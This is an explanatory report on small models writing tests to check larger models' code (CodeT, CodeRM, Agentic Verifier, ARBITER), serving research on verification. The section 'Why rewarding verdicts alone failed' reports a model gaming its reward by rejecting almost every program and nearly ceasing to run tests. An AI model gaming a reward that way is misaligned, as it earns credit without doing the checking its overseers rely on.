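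Test suites used with models do have such gaps. Ma and colleagues found that the tests for half of the problems in CodeForces-CoTs, a public collection of contest problems, missed known errors. The 20% to 40% of model solutions that passed LiveCodeBench, but in which LeetCode then found errors, also got through such gaps. The LeetCode check doesn't show how much selection changed the mix of bugs, because it didn't compare these solutions with the ones LiveCodeBench rejected.

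A company can limit the problem by keeping a separate set of tests that it never uses to select, repair or train programs. Those tests should come from a source with different weaknesses, since another suite from the same weak model may have the same gaps.

### How much of this applies to a weak tester and a strong coder

Researchers have shown that models' programs tend to fail in the same places and that tests written from faulty code often repeat its faults. The selection effect follows from arithmetic whenever a test suite catches some kinds of bugs more often than others, but its size depends on detection rates that none of these experiments measured for a weaker model testing a stronger model's code.

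The claim that a weak tester misses most of a strong coder's remaining bugs is still an inference, because Nogueira and colleagues compared coders with coders, Konstantinou and colleagues used one model in both roles, and Zhao and colleagues used human-written bugs. Hamidi and colleagues' results are some evidence against the claim, since their test suites triggered a larger share of GPT-5-Mini's faults than of Llama 3.3's, and Llama 3.3 is probably the weaker coder.

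If the tester reads the code, its tests probably tend to miss the coder's bugs (a positive covariance in the earlier formula), because it may copy the coder's mistakes. For a tester that sees only the specification, the evidence is too indirect to show how large the overlap is. A direct experiment would have one weak model write tests from the specifications alone and compare their detection rates on a strong coder's and a weak coder's programs, before and after each coder repaired the bugs found by its own tests.

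## What happens when small test writers check larger coders

Several research groups have used small models to check larger models' programs, usually to pick the best of many attempts. A coder may write 64 programs for one problem, only some of them correct, and the tester has to find a correct one. This is easier than judging a single program, because the tester can also compare the attempts.

### Choosing a program by agreement

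*CodeT* (2022) introduced a method in which one model writes both the programs and the tests. Like ConVerTest's cross-check, the method groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and picks a program from the highest-scoring group. The simplest scoring rule multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass.

Suppose that a model writes ten programs for the palindrome task and five tests, one of which, f(99) = 111, has a wrong expected output:

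| Program | Copies | f(120) = 121 | f(123) = 131 | f(45) = 55 | f(99) = 111 | f(1200) = 1221 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Starts at n | 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Compares only the first and last digits | 4 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Counts down | 2 | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The first two rows have the same results, so they form one group of four programs that pass four tests, which scores 4 × 4 = 16. The next group scores 4 × 3 = 12, and the last scores 2 × 1 = 2. CodeT picks from the first group and gets a correct program 75% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick from all ten.

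The remaining 25% comes from the wrong test. Had it expected the right answer, 101, it would have separated the correct programs from the one that starts at n. No scoring rule can correct for this, because the two kinds of program get the same results on these tests.

As with ConVerTest, a bug that enough programs share can also win. CodeT assumes that this is rare.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* measured how much each kind of failure lowers accuracy when a 7-billion-parameter model tests its own programs. With 500 programs per problem, choosing better among the groups would have raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Tests that separated every correct program from the incorrect ones would have added another 5.4 to 18.6 points. On LiveCodeBench, the model wrote no correct program for 57% of the problems.

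CodeT needs many tests as well as many programs. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) reran the method with up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval+ but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where tests take more compute to write because the problems are longer.

### CodeRM: an 8-billion-parameter test writer

CodeT used one model to write both the programs and the tests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, trained a separate small test writer, CodeRM-8B, and used it to check programs written by larger models. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on tests written by the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They kept a test only if a known correct solution passed it, and they filtered out tests that failed to reject incorrect programs written by a weaker model.

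CodeRM picks the program that passes the most tests and ignores how many programs agree, so a common bug has no advantage over a rare one. But in the palindrome example, a program that skipped the palindrome 101 would return 111 for 99, pass all five tests and be picked. Under CodeT's rule, that program would score only 1 × 5 = 5.

The table gives results on HumanEval+. The last column divides CodeRM-8B's gain by the share of programs that were wrong to begin with.

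| Coder | Correct, random pick | Correct, tests by CodeRM-8B | Correct, tests by Llama 3.1 70B | Share of errors CodeRM-8B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% | 86.4% | 85.5% | 20% |

The small tester did about as well as the model that taught it and improved every coder's results. It helped the better coders less, even relative to the number of errors they made. The pattern was similar on MBPP+, where it removed 34% of Llama 3 8B's errors and 10% of Llama 3 70B's. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, however, the best coder, GPT-4o-mini, gained the most, at 4.4 points.

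The HumanEval+ and MBPP+ results could have two explanations. Strong coders may leave the bugs that weak testers miss, or more of their errors may come from problems where every attempt is wrong, so selecting among attempts can't help. We can't distinguish between these explanations without knowing the share of problems that had at least one correct attempt.

More tests helped a lot. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, raising the number to 100 improved the results by 11 points for Llama 3 8B and 5 points for Llama 3 70B. With one test per problem, Google's Gemma 2 27B was a much worse tester than Llama 3.1 70B, but with 100 it was about as good.

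CodeRM-8B shows the same effect. A single test from CodeRM-8B classified 69.6% of programs correctly, compared with 73.7% for one from Llama 3.1 70B. With 100 tests each, CodeRM-8B was ahead, 80.5% to 78.3%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the small model's tests are more varied. However, even with 100 tests, CodeRM-8B rejected 22.7% of correct programs. This does little harm when choosing among many attempts but would be a serious problem for someone checking a single program.

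Most of the gain came without the special training. In another comparison on HumanEval+, programs chosen using the untrained 8B model's tests were correct 66.7% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the trained model's tests. If the coder was Llama 3 8B, as seems likely from the numbers, the untrained model's tests already beat a random pick by 13 points.

### Agentic Verifier: inputs without expected outputs

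Contest problems are harder for this approach because a small model often can't work out the expected output. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the tester write only inputs. Its 30-billion-parameter model, Agentic Verifier, reads the problem and two of the coder's programs. After running code, it writes a generator for a valid input on which the programs give different outputs.

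All the candidate programs then run on each of these inputs. For each input, every program that gives the most common output gets a vote, and the program with the most votes wins. The coder's own programs therefore serve as the oracle. In the palindrome example, the input 1200 splits the ten programs into four that return 1221, four that return 1201 and two that return 1111. The tester has found a good input, but the vote is tied between the right answer, 1221, and a wrong one, 1201.

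This study has the best-documented gap in coding ability between tester and coder. A random program by the coder, Qwen3-235B, is correct on 74.7% of LiveCodeBench problems and 37.1% of problems in OJBench, a harder set. For Qwen3-30B, the figures are 66.2% and 28.9%. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct with different testers, each writing 64 inputs per problem.

| Tester for Qwen3-235B's programs | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
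|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 74.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 78.8% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 79.5% | 43.2% |
| Agentic Verifier (30B, trained) | 82.4% | 47.3% |

Without special training, the weaker model was as useful a tester as the stronger one, but this may not be strong evidence of its skill. Random inputs from generators that Qwen3-30B wrote without looking at the programs did about as well (78.9% and 44.2%), although that method used 512 inputs. Neither untrained model seems to have gained much from reading the programs.

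Training made the difference, and some of the training data came from the stronger model. Ma and colleagues first trained Agentic Verifier on about 60,000 successful searches by Qwen3-235B, the same model whose programs it would later check. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a legal input that separated the two programs, 0 for a legal input that didn't, and −1 for an illegal or missing one. The result shows that a small model can learn to test a larger coder's programs well when it trains on a stronger model's output, but it doesn't show that a small model can learn this without such help.

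### ARBITER: judging one program at a time

CodeT, CodeRM and Agentic Verifier all compare many attempts. In the October 2026 paper that also gave GPT-5.5's results on UOJ-Bench, Deng and colleagues trained a model to judge a single program that may or may not be correct. Their model, ARBITER, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters. It sees the problem and the program, and it can write and run its own tests, but it has no access to official tests or a reference solution. It returns three things:

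- a verdict, which is either "accepted" or a type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a program that is too slow;
- a diagnosis, which explains the suspected bug in words;
- a short program that generates a counterexample.

In one case, ARBITER found a bug in a program that had passed all the official tests. The task was to construct a list of numbers that meets given minimum and maximum constraints. The program stored each minimum and used 0 to mean that there was none, but 0 was also a legal minimum. ARBITER noticed the conflict while reading the code and wrote the smallest possible test, a list of one number whose minimum had to be 0. The program wrongly answered that no such list exists. Experienced testers routinely check zero, but the official tests had missed this bug.

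### Why rewarding verdicts alone failed

Deng and colleagues trained ARBITER by reinforcement learning on 20,000 programs for 6,145 contest problems. In a trial run, they rewarded only correct verdicts. The model's reward rose, but its accuracy on separate problems stayed between 56% and 58%. It also nearly stopped running code, with the average number of tool calls per program falling from 4.9 to less than one.

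The likely reason is that 85% of the training programs were wrong. A model that rejected everything would earn 85% of the possible reward without testing anything. In the final version, most of the reward for rejecting a program depends on proof:

| What ARBITER achieves on an incorrect program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Writes a generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Generates a legal input | 0.10 |
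| Generates an input that breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 |

A model that rejected every program and always supplied a harmless legal input would now average about 0.17. Accepting a correct program scores the full 1.00, because no single input can prove that a program is correct. Always guessing "accepted" would therefore average about 0.15, so guessing either way is no longer worthwhile.

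Like UTGen, ARBITER needs trusted answers during training but not afterwards. Official tests supplied the correct verdicts, and a reference solution and an input checker showed whether each counterexample was genuine. Contest websites have all of this for thousands of problems, but a company may have very little of it for its own software.

### Tools and training

The table gives hack success over UOJ-Bench and a new benchmark, USACO-JUDGE, together. The costs cover only the text that the models generated.

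| Tester | Tools | Hack success | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | no | 16.1% | $0.001 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | yes | 40.6% | $0.006 |
| ARBITER (Qwen3.6-35B after training) | yes | 62.7% | $0.005 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | no | 26.6% | $0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | no | 31.3% | $0.013 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | yes | 57.8% | $0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 75.7% | $1.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 81.5% | $0.29 |

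Running code raised the small model's hack success by 24.5 percentage points, and training added another 22.1. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained about as much from tools, so the effect isn't limited to one model, and it fits the argument that execution can make up for a weak tester. In the CodeHacker experiment, removing parts of the agent's toolkit made little difference, but every model there could still run code.

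With tools and training, ARBITER broke more programs in one attempt than its base model broke in eight attempts without them. It still broke far fewer than the two strongest models, even though they had no tools in this comparison. The gap was wider on UOJ-Bench's covert faults, where ARBITER broke 50.7% of the programs and GPT-5.5 broke 77.0%. But one review by Opus 4.8 costs as much as about 250 by ARBITER.

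UOJ-Bench's hacking tasks contain only incorrect programs, so they can't measure false alarms. Deng and colleagues therefore built USACO-JUDGE, which has 900 programs, a third of them correct, for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). On the harder problems, the small model, ARBITER, rejected 33% of the correct programs, about the same as Opus 4.8 (32%). The untrained model with tools rejected 39%, and GPT-5.5 rejected 20%. Any of these rates would be a burden for a developer whose code is usually right.

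### Selecting from a larger coder's programs

Deng and colleagues also used ARBITER to choose among programs written by Qwen3-235B. They had ARBITER review each program separately, one or eight times, then picked at random among the programs it accepted most often. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct, for pools of 8 and 64 programs.

| Method | LiveCodeBench, 8 | LiveCodeBench, 64 | OJBench, 8 | OJBench, 64 |
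|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 74.7% | 74.7% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| CodeT | 78.8% | 79.2% | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| CodeRM | 79.3% | 80.3% | 40.4% | 39.5% |
| Agentic Verifier | 81.6% | 82.9% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| ARBITER, one review | 85.0% | 87.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| ARBITER, eight reviews | 85.9% | 89.3% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| Perfect choice | 88.0% | 92.6% | 55.6% | 62.1% |

For pools of 64 programs, reviewing each program once achieved 73% of the gain possible with perfect selection on LiveCodeBench and 65% on OJBench. The comparison with the other methods is less exact because their figures come from the Agentic Verifier study, whereas ARBITER chose from newly generated programs, and because the methods used different amounts of compute. Qwen3-30B wrote the tests in the CodeT and CodeRM rows, so a weaker coder was testing a stronger one there too, and the gains were modest.

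When tests are imperfect, choosing from more candidate programs can lower accuracy. When Qwen3-30B tested its own programs on LiveCodeBench, CodeT's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 70.5% as the pool grew from 8 programs to 64. With perfect selection, accuracy would have risen from 81.1% to 86.3%, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct program.

This can happen when a shared mistake scores higher on average than the correct answer. In a pool of eight, the correct group sometimes wins by luck, but in a pool of 64 it rarely does. The fall of 2.2 points amounts to only about four of the 175 problems, so it may be partly chance. Across the ten pairings of five benchmarks with two coders, CodeT's accuracy fell in three and rose by half a point on average.

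CodeRM's rule did worse with the larger pool in six of the ten cases. Its different weakness is that one odd program that happens to match the wrong tests can win alone. If one program in 50 is like that, the chance of having at least one in the pool is 15% with eight programs and 73% with 64. Agentic Verifier improved with the larger pool in all ten cases.

### Helping a larger coder repair its programs

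A tester can also send a program back with an explanation. Deng and colleagues tried this on USACO problems with GPT-OSS-120B as the coder. GPT-OSS-120B was a somewhat better coder than ARBITER's base model, Qwen3.6-35B. On the medium-difficulty problems, for example, its starting programs averaged 62.8 points out of 100, compared with 52.4 for Qwen3.6-35B.

On the hardest problems, GPT-OSS's starting programs averaged 12.8 points. After eight revisions without feedback, the average was 21.8. With ARBITER's verdicts and diagnoses, it was 32.8, although ARBITER could also stop the revisions early by accepting a program. The smaller model's feedback therefore contained information that the larger model had not found by rereading its own code.

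The diagnosis was usually more useful for repairs than the counterexample. Replacing the diagnosis with the counterexample generator lowered the average on the hardest problems from 32.8 to 26.3, and the diagnosis did better in ten of twelve comparisons across both coders. This weakens the argument that weak testers are useful because a developer can rerun a failing test without trusting the tester's reasoning, since a coder that relies on the diagnosis has to trust it. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and found 83% correct.

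In the most striking case, GPT-OSS worked on the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary school students that allows 50 submissions per problem. For most problems, it wrote 50 programs for each scored part and revised them in up to five rounds using ARBITER's feedback before submitting any. Its expected score rose from 240.5 points to 385.5, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.1. When GPT-OSS instead used submissions to get feedback from the official judge, its expected score was 334.6.

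That last comparison shows how useful a private checker is when submissions are limited. It doesn't show that ARBITER's feedback is better than the judge's, because the version with ARBITER started many more programs and its reviews didn't count as submissions. There are also other ways to win a gold medal. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B had reached gold on the 2025 problems by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking them.

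### Was the tester weaker than the coder?

ARBITER is much smaller than Qwen3-235B, but it may not be a weaker coder. Its base model came out in April 2026, about nine months after the version of Qwen3-235B whose programs ARBITER checked. Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the same problems ARBITER or its base model can solve. The selection results therefore show that a small, cheap model can usefully check a larger one, but not necessarily that a weaker coder can check a stronger one.

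Two comparisons show how ARBITER's misses change with the coder. The figures are the share of each coder's incorrect programs that ARBITER wrongly accepted.

| Experiment | Weaker coder | Stronger coder |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Qwen3-30B: 3.6% | Qwen3-235B: 6.3% |
| Repair | Qwen3.6-35B: 2.7% | GPT-OSS-120B: 9.7% |

In both experiments, ARBITER missed a larger share of the stronger coder's errors than of the weaker coder's. This supports the claim that stronger coders' bugs are harder to catch. But ARBITER still rejected more than 90% of the stronger coders' incorrect programs, so the claim that a small tester misses most of a larger coder's bugs is wrong for these models and problems.

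The repair figures are also weak evidence that ARBITER and Qwen3.6-35B, which are versions of the same model, don't share blind spots. If they did, ARBITER should have missed a larger share of Qwen3.6-35B's errors than of GPT-OSS's, but it missed a far smaller share. The evidence is weak because ARBITER kept reviewing each program until it accepted a version or the revisions ran out. A coder stuck on an obvious error added another correct rejection in every round, which lowered the share of misses, and Qwen3.6-35B got stuck more often than GPT-OSS.

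ARBITER also rejected 11.7% of Qwen3-235B's correct programs in the selection experiment. At these rates, if 5% of a coder's programs were wrong, only about 30% of the programs ARBITER rejected would be wrong.

The most relevant data would be ARBITER's results on programs by much stronger coders. USACO-JUDGE includes programs by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, three other models and five human programmers, but Deng and colleagues do not report ARBITER's success rate for each author. Readers can't calculate it from the published data alone, because *USACO Judge*, the description of the public dataset, lists each program's code, verdict and score but not its author. ARBITER broke 79.4% of the incorrect programs for the harder problems, but its success rate on those by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be much lower.
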